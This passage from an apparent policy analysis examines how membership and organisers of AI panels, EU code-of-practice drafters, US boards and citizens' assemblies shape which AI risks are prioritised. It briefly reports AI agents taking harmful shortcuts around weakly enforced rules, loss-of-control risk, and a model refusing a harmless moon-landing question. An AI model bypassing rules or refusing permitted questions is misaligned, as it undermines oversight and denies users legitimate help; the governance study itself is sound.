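The panel was cautious about what the incident proved. According to its summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* contains no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The panel reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt, but made no recommendations.

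Critics accepted that the incident was serious but objected to how the panel framed it. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the panel had treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery inside the model. In their view, agents with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules will predictably take harmful shortcuts. They wanted the panel to start from the company's legal liability, which does not depend on disputed claims about catastrophe. The panel had discussed liability but stressed difficult questions about causation and losses too large for one firm to cover.

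In its press release, the panel acknowledged the company's part, calling neglected cybersecurity basics the "immediate lesson" of the incident, but it described the problem with training methods as more serious. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a similar complaint about the preliminary report in July. The panel had defined AI in a way that left out the people who build it, although it also wrote that design and deployment decisions were the main drivers of harm.

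Both sides agree that the risk belongs on the agenda but disagree about how to frame it. A panel with several liability lawyers might have written a different brief about the same incident. We can't be sure, because Dignum and Ericson reached the legal framing even though they work on AI and aren't lawyers.

### Independence from governments, companies and donors

Before the UN's AI panel existed, governments argued about who should influence it. Oweke, who took part as a representative of a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the negotiations in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

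Both sides could claim to be protecting the panel. Governments from developing countries had reason to fear that an independent panel would reflect the interests of the places where most AI researchers work. Richer countries could point to government delegates' fights over wording at the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. The final resolution contained little about procedure, so the panel's leaders had to write its rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Oweke points out that all member states decide on such rules together in the older climate and biodiversity bodies.

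Despite wide agreement that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies. A stricter rule in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have barred people with direct ties to industry or government from the main committee, but allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group.

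If four members each rated concentration of power one point lower than everyone else did, the panel's average of 40 scores would fall by only 0.1. But the panel works by broad consensus, and a few determined members can have more influence over wording than over an average. The panel did criticize the industry in its published text, writing that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill" and objecting to the power of a handful of firms. Earlier drafts would show whether the criticism had once been harsher.

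The panel named four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth comes from the technology sector. In July, Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel had published neither the amounts nor any declarations of individual members' interests. They pointed out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. They said these omissions were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

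The dispute grew on September 25, four days after the brief appeared. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose work it had assessed. According to the headline, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. That is a significant admission for a body whose main asset is its independence, but it does not show that the conflicts affected the panel's judgments.

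The panel's existing safeguards mostly address direct influence. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the panel said in its September press release that its findings needed no UN approval. Neither assurance would reveal subtler influence, which can occur without instructions when donors and members share an outlook.

It is also unclear whether such ties would lead members to play down risks or emphasize them. Members might go easy on a company, but Tucker and colleagues think that alarming accounts of uncontrollable agents can help companies by making their models seem more powerful. If so, even a brief about an OpenAI failure would not show whether members were biased.

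### What the climate panel's authors have in common

Researchers have studied the makeup of the IPCC for much longer than the makeup of AI panels. *Patterns of Authorship in the IPCC Working Group III Report* (Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues, 2016) examines the people who wrote the IPCC's 2014 assessment of ways to limit climate change. It traces where they had trained and worked, and which of them had written papers together.

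The study found large inequalities between rich and poor countries. British and American institutions dominated the authors' training, and a small number of authors wrote together regularly. Economists, engineers and natural scientists were central to the work, and humanities scholars had almost no part in it.

Corbera and colleagues inferred from these findings about the authors that a close-knit group influenced how the IPCC defined the problem of limiting climate change. That is plausible, but they had no assessment by different authors for comparison. Economists and engineers also write much of the research on cutting emissions, so other authors might have summarized it in similar terms. Governments help define the IPCC's questions too, which makes the authors' effect on framing even harder to isolate.

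Corbera and colleagues also doubted that authors from more countries would necessarily bring a wider range of views, since many had similar training and careers. The same doubt applies to the UN's AI panel. Of its eight members from African countries, four hold posts at universities in Princeton, Zurich, Luxembourg and Canada, and a fifth leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. People who work abroad can still know their home countries well, and the member in Luxembourg co-founded an AI center at a university in Burkina Faso. But for a different view of how AI will affect wages, the panel might learn more from a labor economist than from a computer scientist from a country not yet represented.

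## What changes when companies or civil society hold the seats?

Companies that build AI have a financial interest in which risks a government treats as urgent, because those risks are likely to lead to rules and costs. Drafts and insider accounts show how two European bodies changed their texts. Companies held about half the seats on the first and none on the second, but both softened a passage that large companies disliked.

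### The EU's expert group of 2018

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and recommend policies and investments. The Commission called for up to 30 members, but the group grew to 52. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) cites internal documents showing that officials had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer company representatives.

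Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 members from companies, or 26 including industry associations, which was half the group. Only four members were experts in ethics. The numbers changed as people left. The final 50 members were 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies, according to *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022).

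These labels don't show all of the members' ties to industry. EUobserver found that at least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding from large technology companies. One was Luciano Floridi, whose Oxford laboratory received money from Google and Microsoft. He said that funders had no influence on his work. Mohamed Abdalla, who researches technology companies' lobbying, told EUobserver that funding can have an effect without changing anyone's mind, because critics of the companies are less likely to apply for posts that the companies fund.

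Breton defended the number of companies by arguing that the group's mandate was to advise on investment as well as ethics, so it needed firms of different sizes from different sectors. This is a good reason to consult many companies about investment, but a weaker one for having the same people write the ethics guidelines.

### How "red lines" became "critical concerns"

The group asked two members to draft a list of red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They were Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

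Metzinger told EUobserver that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, ordered him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. He also said that industry members threatened to quit the group unless the term was removed. The draft that the Commission published in December 2018 presented the proposed red lines as examples of "critical concerns". In slides for a European Parliament event the following March, Metzinger (2019) wrote that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that industry had dominated the guidelines.

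Other members disagreed about whether this was a fair compromise. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer groups, told Klöver and Fanta that the industry association DigitalEurope had worked to remove the term "red lines". DigitalEurope's director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, was also a member of the group. *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms*, a 2019 WIRED article, quotes her as saying that the group's work was balanced and that Europe had to avoid misuse of AI without stopping innovation. Microsoft, which had no seat but belonged to DigitalEurope, publicly praised the choice of "concerns" over "red lines".

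The timing suggests that members were responsible for removing the red lines. These were gone before the public saw a draft, so public comments cannot have caused their removal. Companies could still have lobbied the Commission privately, and the account of the ultimatum comes from Metzinger, who lost the argument. Members' employers also didn't reliably predict their positions, since a Zalando employee had helped write the list.

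Academics and civil society members could block text too. When Google's representative suggested copying a passage from the company's ethics guidelines, members including a professor from Vienna and a trade unionist refused. But the EU later followed its guidelines with legislation. Its AI Act, which came into force in 2024, bans some forms of social scoring, one of the uses on Metzinger and Bergmann's list.

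### Two academics and the long-term risks

The group also deleted a section on long-term risks, and here the objection came from academics. Metzinger and others had written that AI systems might one day become independent of people or develop consciousness. They considered this very unlikely but thought Europe should not ignore it. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw if the passage remained. The final guidelines contain only a footnote saying that some members saw superintelligence as a possible long-term risk and many others considered it unrealistic.

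Two votes out of 52 are only 4 percent of the total and would rarely decide anything. A threat to resign can have much more effect, because a prominent member's departure would embarrass whoever appointed the group. The threat works like a veto under a unanimity rule, and members who don't represent companies can use it too.

Dignum's later work suggests that this was a settled view. In 2026 she was among the critics who accused the UN's AI panel of giving too much prominence to catastrophic risks. The choice of these particular academics may have affected the agenda, but an appointer who knew only that they were academics could not have predicted how, since Metzinger, who was on the other side, was also an academic. Häggström, an outsider, writes in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he and Metzinger worked together on passages that never reached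 the final version.

### Who wrote the code of practice?

Under the AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act defines these as risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that significantly affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition leaves open which risks qualify, so the Commission organized a voluntary code of practice to spell out how companies could comply, including a list of risks to assess.

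Euronews (2025) reports that the Commission appointed 13 experts, rather than companies, to draft the code, while about 1,000 participants could comment. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), officials chose the 13 for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests, and for a mix of genders and countries. Yoshua Bengio led the working group on technical safeguards, and Matthias Samwald led the one on assessing risk. The first draft alone drew 354 submissions.

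But participants did not have equal access to the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, describes separate workshops where model developers met the chairs. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the invited firms. About 350 other organizations had to rely on larger meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organizers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

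Google complained to the Commission of the opposite imbalance, saying that other participants heavily outnumbered developers, which was true by headcount. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. According to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), the Commission again gave a few leading American companies privileged access in the final weeks.

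The consultants who supported the process also had ties to developers. Corporate Europe Observatory found that one of the three had won an award as a Microsoft partner and that another, a think tank, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarized written comments for the drafters. Like the ministry staff who serve Norwegian commissions, they may have influenced what the appointed experts read, although nobody has shown that they favored their clients.

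### Four versions of the list

The drafters began with six compulsory risks and ended with four:

| Version | Risks that every signatory had to assess | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Compulsory |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human oversight, manipulation, discrimination | Compulsory |
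| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation | Optional |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Not among the four, but companies must look for other risks to fundamental rights |

The second draft no longer listed automated AI research separately but mentioned it under loss of human oversight. It also introduced a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration", which included privacy violations and sexual images of children. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, write that this draft already made large-scale discrimination an optional risk, but the draft still lists it among the five compulsory risks.

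The demotion came in the third draft. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) quotes the draft's long list of optional risks, which also included risks to the environment, financial stability and democratic processes. A company had to assess such a risk further only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

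The final code partly reversed this. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories must list possible systemic risks from their models, including risks to fundamental rights. But they must always treat the four named risks as systemic, while they can conclude that discrimination by their own model is not. Torchio and Goodger therefore overstate the change when they welcome it as the end of the two-tier list.

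### Why did discrimination move?

Google and Microsoft had asked for this change. In lobbying papers sent to EU member states and obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, both companies used identical wording to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become optional. The change appeared in the next draft of the code. Civil society groups had wanted the opposite. In its comments on the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) asked the drafters to delete "large-scale" and "illegal" so that companies would have to consider more kinds of discrimination.

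The drafters gave a legal reason. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) reports that they accepted that the optional risks were serious but thought them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They also read the Act as covering only risks that arise from the most advanced capabilities. On this reading, when a new model unfairly rejects job applicants, the harm isn't specific to advanced models, because much older software could cause it too.

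CDT replied that the Act's own explanatory text mentions harmful bias and discrimination, and that the other laws mostly apply to online platforms or finished AI products, not to the models inside them. It also cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act told the responsible commissioner in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that they had never intended to make assessing risks to rights and democracy voluntary. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EUs Code* (2025) warned that companies could avoid sharing information about optional risks by not selecting them.

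The legal argument doesn't fully explain the timing, because the Act did not change between December and March. The second draft kept discrimination compulsory even though its criteria already included "specific to high-impact capabilities". But the drafters had warned in December that they had not had time to reconsider everything, so they may have applied the criterion more strictly on a second look. The chairs' statement with the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, fits a sincere legal view. In it, they repeated that systemic risks must be specific to frontier capabilities and mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints".

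A change of members is the least likely reason discrimination came off the list, because the same appointed group led the drafting from the first version to the last. Lobbying, a stricter reading of the law and the Commission's growing interest in competitiveness are all plausible causes, and they may have combined. The American government was also pressing the EU to relax its rules.

The companies' strongest leverage was probably their freedom to refuse to sign. The code was voluntary, and Meta and Google had both cast doubt on whether they would join. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without them. The industry members of the 2018 group made a similar threat while holding seats, so companies can evidently apply this pressure with or without one.

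### Were the American bodies different?

The American bodies included more company leaders, but there is less evidence that those leaders set the agenda. In late 2023, four senators led by Chuck Schumer held nine AI Insight Forums, closed meetings with more than 150 invited participants overall. The heads of Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI attended the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. The senators had chosen a subject for each forum, including jobs, elections, privacy, copyright, national security and "doomsday scenarios". They also wrote the resulting policy roadmap themselves, so the participants were more like witnesses than panel members.

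The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board, appointed in April 2024, was a more conventional advisory body. Of its 22 founding members, 13 led companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Delta Air Lines. Six came from civil society, research organizations or universities, and three held government posts. Companies held 59 percent of the seats, a larger share than in the European expert group.

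The board's job was to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport. In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that covered three kinds of danger: attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install them. But the department had used the same three categories in guidelines it issued that April, before the board first met, so the members did not choose them, though they may have influenced the advice about who should do what. The Trump administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees in January 2025, too soon to tell whether the board would have added other categories.

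### Asking about influence and measuring it

Experts on American AI policy think companies have influence in many ways besides holding seats. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 of them about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation toward its own interests. The experts named these channels most often:

| Channel | Interviews mentioning it (of 17) |
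|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence over researchers | 10 |
| Information management, or influence over what policymakers know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

These numbers count the experts who mentioned each channel and don't measure how well it works. Lobbying is easier to notice than a friendly relationship with a university, and 17 people are too few to treat a difference of two or three mentions as meaningful. The experts were also describing attempts at influence in general, so the interviews cannot show how often companies changed a list of risks.

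A more direct method is to compare what each side requested with what later drafts contained. Even a short comparison for the code of practice shows that companies did not get everything they wanted:

| Request | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Make discrimination optional | Google and Microsoft | The drafters did so in the third draft |
| Broaden the discrimination risk | CDT | The drafters kept the narrower wording, then made the risk optional |
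| Loosen the duty to check outside data for copyright | Google and Microsoft | The third draft asked only for "reasonable efforts" |
| Weaken outside evaluation of models | Technology companies | The final code kept outside evaluations, with exemptions |
| Make risks to rights compulsory again | Civil society groups and lawmakers | Companies must look for them, but they are not among the four named risks |

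This sample is too small to calculate anyone's success rate, and it favors disputes that campaigners publicized. Researchers could do much better with all 354 submissions on the first draft. They would need to separate requests that changed the drafters' minds from those the drafters were already inclined to accept, perhaps by comparing the submissions with unpublished working drafts.

Such a study should account for differences between companies. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face criticized the list of compulsory risks and wanted developers to focus on more immediate concerns. The drafters had invited Hugging Face to the same workshops as Google and Microsoft. An "industry" seat could therefore have gone to a firm that wanted less attention to distant risks or to one that wanted less attention to discrimination.

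### Should companies have seats?

The best argument for giving companies seats is that they have information nobody else has, including unpublished test results, records of misuse and plans for future models. They also know how a rule would work in practice. The first draft of the code would have required companies' risk reports to match the documents they used for internal decisions. Some respondents warned that legal departments might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. This might have discouraged research the drafters wanted, and they removed the requirement.

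Companies can also carry out what they agree to. Torchio and Goodger report that by September 2025 most Western developers of general-purpose models had supported the code or announced that they would, and only one of the largest had refused. A stricter list might have protected fewer people if no developer had signed it.

However, the drafters got both the warning and the signatures through written comments and workshops, without giving companies a seat. A seat would also let companies help decide, and people have a reason to oppose rules that would cost their employers money. Doctors whose own work was under assessment were likewise more critical of the criteria, and members of American drug committees who had ties only to a drug's maker were more likely to vote for the drug. Company members can also threaten to leave, as they reportedly did in 2018, before anyone outside the body knows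 what is in dispute.

Letting companies give evidence but not vote, as NICE did with its subject experts, would keep most of the benefits. This works well only if others can hear and answer the evidence. The organizers of the code had promised to circulate minutes of the developers' workshops, but sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants never received them. Publishing the minutes, with trade secrets removed, would have taken little effort and let CDT reply to the arguments about discrimination before the third draft came out.

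The code is an interim measure until European standards for AI are ready, and companies have actual seats on the committee that drafts those standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55 percent of the committee's 143 members represented corporate interests (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). If the committee takes over the list of systemic risks, supporters of a compulsory check for discrimination may have to persuade a body with a corporate majority.

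## What do randomly chosen citizens put on the list?

Companies and campaign groups seek seats on deliberating bodies because they care which risks end up on the list. A citizens' panel fills its seats by lot, so nobody can pick members for their opinions. But the organizers still decide what to ask, which speakers to invite and how to run the discussion. These choices could affect the list as much as hand-picking the members would.

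### How a lottery fills the seats

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while it was chairing meetings of EU governments. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes the steps:

1. The organizers wrote to 16,200 randomly chosen addresses, and 1,170 people volunteered.
2. A second draw among the volunteers selected 60 people who roughly matched the population by region, language, sex, social background and origin. Young people got extra seats.
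3. On the first weekend, the citizens watched demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, wrote down questions and put them to experts.
4. On the second weekend, they discussed themes they had chosen in small groups with facilitators, and experts answered more questions.
5. On the third weekend, experts commented on the draft, and the citizens revised it and voted on each message.

Each citizen received 320 euros, and the organizers provided childcare. Only three of the 60 dropped out.

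In November 2025, the AI Center at EPFL, a Swiss federal university, used much the same method for a citizens' assembly on AI. According to its *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the center wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a survey, 177 offered to take part for four days, and 40 did.

A lottery like this still selects for people who are willing to take part. Only 2.5 percent of the people invited in Switzerland volunteered, and the volunteers were somewhat more educated and less right-wing than the other people who answered the survey. The organizers partly corrected these differences in the second draw. They didn't balance the group by opinion of AI, although the survey had asked about it.

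The size of a panel also affects which views it includes. The People's Panel on AI, which met alongside the Bletchley summit in 2023, had 12 members. If one person in 20 holds a certain view, a random group of 12 has a 54 percent chance of including nobody who holds it. For a group of 60, the chance is 5 percent.

### Citizens' lists and experts' lists

The Belgian organizers asked how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European governments and companies should focus on for the next five years. The citizens answered with nine messages. The Swiss citizens made 20 proposals under five issues. Saeri and colleagues were running their Delphi study that same autumn, so we can set both lists beside the five risks that experts rated most severe:

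| Risk | Belgian panel, April 2024 | Swiss assembly, November 2025 | Experts' top five, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Own message | Own issue | No |
| Deepfakes and false information | Own message | Part of an issue on labeling | Yes |
| Concentration of power | Own message | No | Yes |
| Environmental harm | Own message | Brief mention | No |
| Dependence on AI, less human contact | Part of a message | Part of an issue | No |
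| Harm to artists and authors | Part of a message | Part of an issue | No |
| Cyberattacks and cybercrime | Part of a message | Part of an issue | Yes, with weapons |
| Dangerous capabilities | No | No | Yes |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Yes, with cyberattacks |
| A race between developers or states | No | No | Yes |

Both groups of citizens gave work its own heading and left out biological weapons. Both also wanted to protect artists, a concern that rarely appears near the top of experts' lists. The Belgians did discuss war, but mainly to insist that people remain responsible for what machines do.

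The Belgian citizens and the experts nearly contradicted each other on competition. The experts feared that a race would lead developers to release unsafe systems, while the citizens worried that Europe was falling behind and wanted it to invest more and decide faster. But the organizers had asked the citizens about Europe's future, and they might have seen the race differently if asked about the whole world.

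Neither citizens' list has a heading for discrimination. In the Swiss survey, 50 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned about biased decisions, the lowest figure among the six problems in the question. This fits the American surveys, in which people who worked on AI placed fairness relatively higher than the public did.

The comparison is slightly unfair to both groups because the experts estimated how much harm each of 24 preset categories would do, while the citizens created their own categories and proposed government actions. A citizen could therefore consider a bioweapon the worst danger but have no proposal for addressing it.

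### How loss of control dropped off the Swiss list

Before the Swiss assembly met, 63 percent of survey respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Respondents could choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. The published percentages imply that about 40 percent chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, and about 17 percent chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers.

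The assembly reversed this order. It made work one of its five issues, proposing retraining and a tax on AI providers whose products destroy jobs. Uncontrollable AI appears only in the preamble, where the citizens called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on its power to make decisions by itself.

It isn't clear why. The 40 members may already have been less worried than the 734 respondents. Speakers may have said little about the subject. The format could also have discouraged the citizens from choosing it, because they had to write two objectives and several practical proposals for each issue. Switzerland can pay for retraining or set up a police task force on cybercrime, but it is much harder to say what the country could do about an uncontrollable system built in California. The citizens cut eight groups of issues to five by merging some and setting aside one, which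 the EPFL AI Center does not identify.

### Forums with narrower questions

The 12 members of the People's Panel followed the AI Fringe, a series of events that ran separately from the Bletchley summit. The AI Fringe later explained, in a collection of perspectives, that its organizers wanted to go beyond frontier AI, the summit's focus. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023) reports that members were glad to hear about creative industries, education, jobs and elections, and were also glad that the Bletchley Declaration recognized the importance of AI safety. So they welcomed attention to present harms without objecting to the summit's focus on frontier AI.

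Companies have organized much larger forums, but these were about the companies' own products. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers a deliberative poll in which 1,545 people in four countries discussed the principles that chatbots should follow. In a November 2025 forum, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes this forum as a joint project with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of letting them handle medical or financial matters. They became more open to this if the agent had to get approval before finalizing an action.

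According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Those questions would have given participants little reason to raise a fear that agents might escape human control.

Academic organizers narrow the agenda as well. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about people. They discussed jobs, health care, housing and consumer rights, and the organizers left out generative AI. This is a sensible way to get advice on one law, but we can't learn from it whether the participants thought discrimination was more urgent than bioweapons.

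The Global Dialogues, run by a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project, reach more countries. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds in which more than 6,000 people in 70 countries answered questions online and gave their reasons. But here too the organizers pick a subject for each round. The sixth round was about AI agents, and the eighth, which the project describes in *Built on Shared Knowledge*, was about how to share the wealth that AI creates.

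### Rules for a chatbot, written by the public

In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked the public to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Participants did not talk to one another, so the process was closer to a vote than to a citizens' assembly.

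After removing duplicates, nonsense and off-topic suggestions, the team had 275 statements and 38,252 votes. An algorithm sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the team scored each statement like this:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The team kept the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own rules. This put the cutoff at 0.723. Suppose group A contains two-thirds of the voters, and 99 percent of group A but only 70 percent of group B agree with a statement. The statement has 89 percent support overall, but it fails because it scores only 0.69. This formula gave the smaller group considerable power to block what the larger one wanted, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, calls the process a kind of majority rule.

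About half of the concepts in the public's and the company's rules overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity, balanced information and access for people with disabilities. Its rules also more often described behavior to encourage than behavior to avoid.

The two lists differ most on loss of control. Fifteen of the company's 58 rules concern threats to humanity, power-seeking or an AI system's own desires and identity. Only two of the public's 75 rules are plainly about such dangers. One opposes AI that controls or rules people, and the other AI that threatens humanity.

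That gap exaggerates the difference in opinion, because the team merged similar statements from the public but left the repetitions in the company's rules. Participants had suggested at least three versions of the rule against AI ruling people. But the threat to humanity was among the 21 examples the organizers wrote to get people started, so we can't be sure the public would have raised it unprompted.

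Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their rules. The model with the public's rules showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested, including disability, and did equally well on language and mathematics. When they asked whether the moon landing was fake, this model explained the evidence, and the model with the company's rules refused to answer. None of their tests measured power-seeking, so we don't know whether having fewer rules about it made a difference.

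### Do the briefing experts replace the appointer?

Newcomers to the subject depend heavily on whoever briefs them, so a lottery may only shift the organizers' influence from choosing members to choosing speakers.

Both assemblies show traces of this. In Switzerland, the main speaker on the first day was Marcel Salathé, a professor at the center that organized and helped fund the assembly. His introduction included open AI models and Swiss initiatives. The citizens later asked for long-term public funding for AI research, and named Salathé's university and Apertus, a Swiss open model, as examples of recipients. They might have proposed this anyway, since 57 percent of survey respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 percent for technology companies. In Belgium, the citizens supported their message on the environment with a comparison they had learned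 during the panel, that 14 billion views of one online video used as much energy as all the households in Ghent use in a year.

The Belgian organizers skipped the usual opening lecture on AI and its challenges because it would have given the panel a "framework". They started with what the citizens already thought and had speakers respond to that. This was a good precaution, but the demonstrations may have had a similar effect to a lecture. They showed AI at work in fields like health, media and job placement, whereas a system that has escaped human control is hard to demonstrate.

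After the Swiss assembly, participants rated the center's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. This rating is weak evidence that the speakers covered every important risk, because newcomers are unlikely to notice when one is left out.

These assemblies also don't show directly whether citizens give catastrophic risks higher or lower priority after a briefing, because neither assembly published before-and-after figures on those risks. In Belgium, average agreement that AI's development is worrying fell from 3.5 to 2.8 out of 5, and trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8. The Swiss citizens also became more favorable to AI. At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, where the main speaker believed AI could cause human extinction, the audience became more worried. The audiences and questions differed, but the pattern is what we would expect if the choice of speaker mattered a great deal.

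A single phrase in the briefing materials could also affect which risks people prioritize. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), which gives Americans background information before asking for their views, introduced attacks on energy grids and the takeover of military weapons as examples of "long term or hypothetical" concerns. Someone who reads this first may well rank those dangers lower.

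Organizers have two main safeguards, outside review and control groups. Academics and groups including the Center for Democracy and Technology reviewed the balance of the briefing materials for the 2025 forum on agents. The Colorado project used a control group of people who answered the same questions without taking part. A control group can show that the event as a whole changed opinions, but not what a different briefing would have done, because all participants get the same one.

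The direct test would be to split one panel randomly in half and give each half a different briefing. No published AI panel seems to have done this, though it would be fairly easy. The 2025 forum could have had about 250 people in each half. With groups that size, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of nine percentage points in the share who name loss of control as a priority. In practice, the gap would have to be somewhat larger, because people in the same discussion group influence one another.

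### Did anyone act on the results?

The clearest effect is a small change Anthropic made in 2024, when it added a rule from the public's list to the rules for its Claude 3 models. The rule is that the models should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Adding it did not change which dangers the company considered most urgent.

The Belgian citizens were surprised that the EU's AI Act treated deepfakes as low risk and asked lawmakers to reclassify them as high risk, but negotiators had already settled the text. Press Club Brussels published the conclusion that some gap remained between the citizens' concerns and the Act, especially on deepfakes and the environment. Belgian and European officials responded at a ceremony in May 2024, but nobody seems to have traced a policy change to the panel. No public authority had committed to act on the Swiss assembly's proposals.

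Meta lists what it learned from the 2025 forum but names no product or policy that it changed. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at Cohere, said the results underscored the importance of Cohere's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards, which suggests that companies may find such forums most useful when the public agrees with them.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a more powerful citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both frontier AI companies and national governments. That independence would keep the most interested parties from writing the assembly's question. The assembly would still need people to explain frontier AI, and many of those who know the most about it work for the companies.

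## When does a panel of similar experts do better than a broad one?

Citizens depend on experts for facts, but experts have no special authority to decide which harms matter most. Ranking AI risks involves both facts and values. A deliberating body must notice a risk, estimate how likely and severe it is, weigh it against other kinds of harm, and persuade people to accept the result. The best mix of members may differ for each task.

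### Noticing a risk

A risk gets onto the agenda if one member brings it up and the others take it seriously. Twelve computer scientists who have read the same papers will mostly think of the same risks, so the twelfth adds little. Replacing two of them with a bank fraud investigator and an energy economist would probably add several risks, and the panel would still have ten computer scientists.

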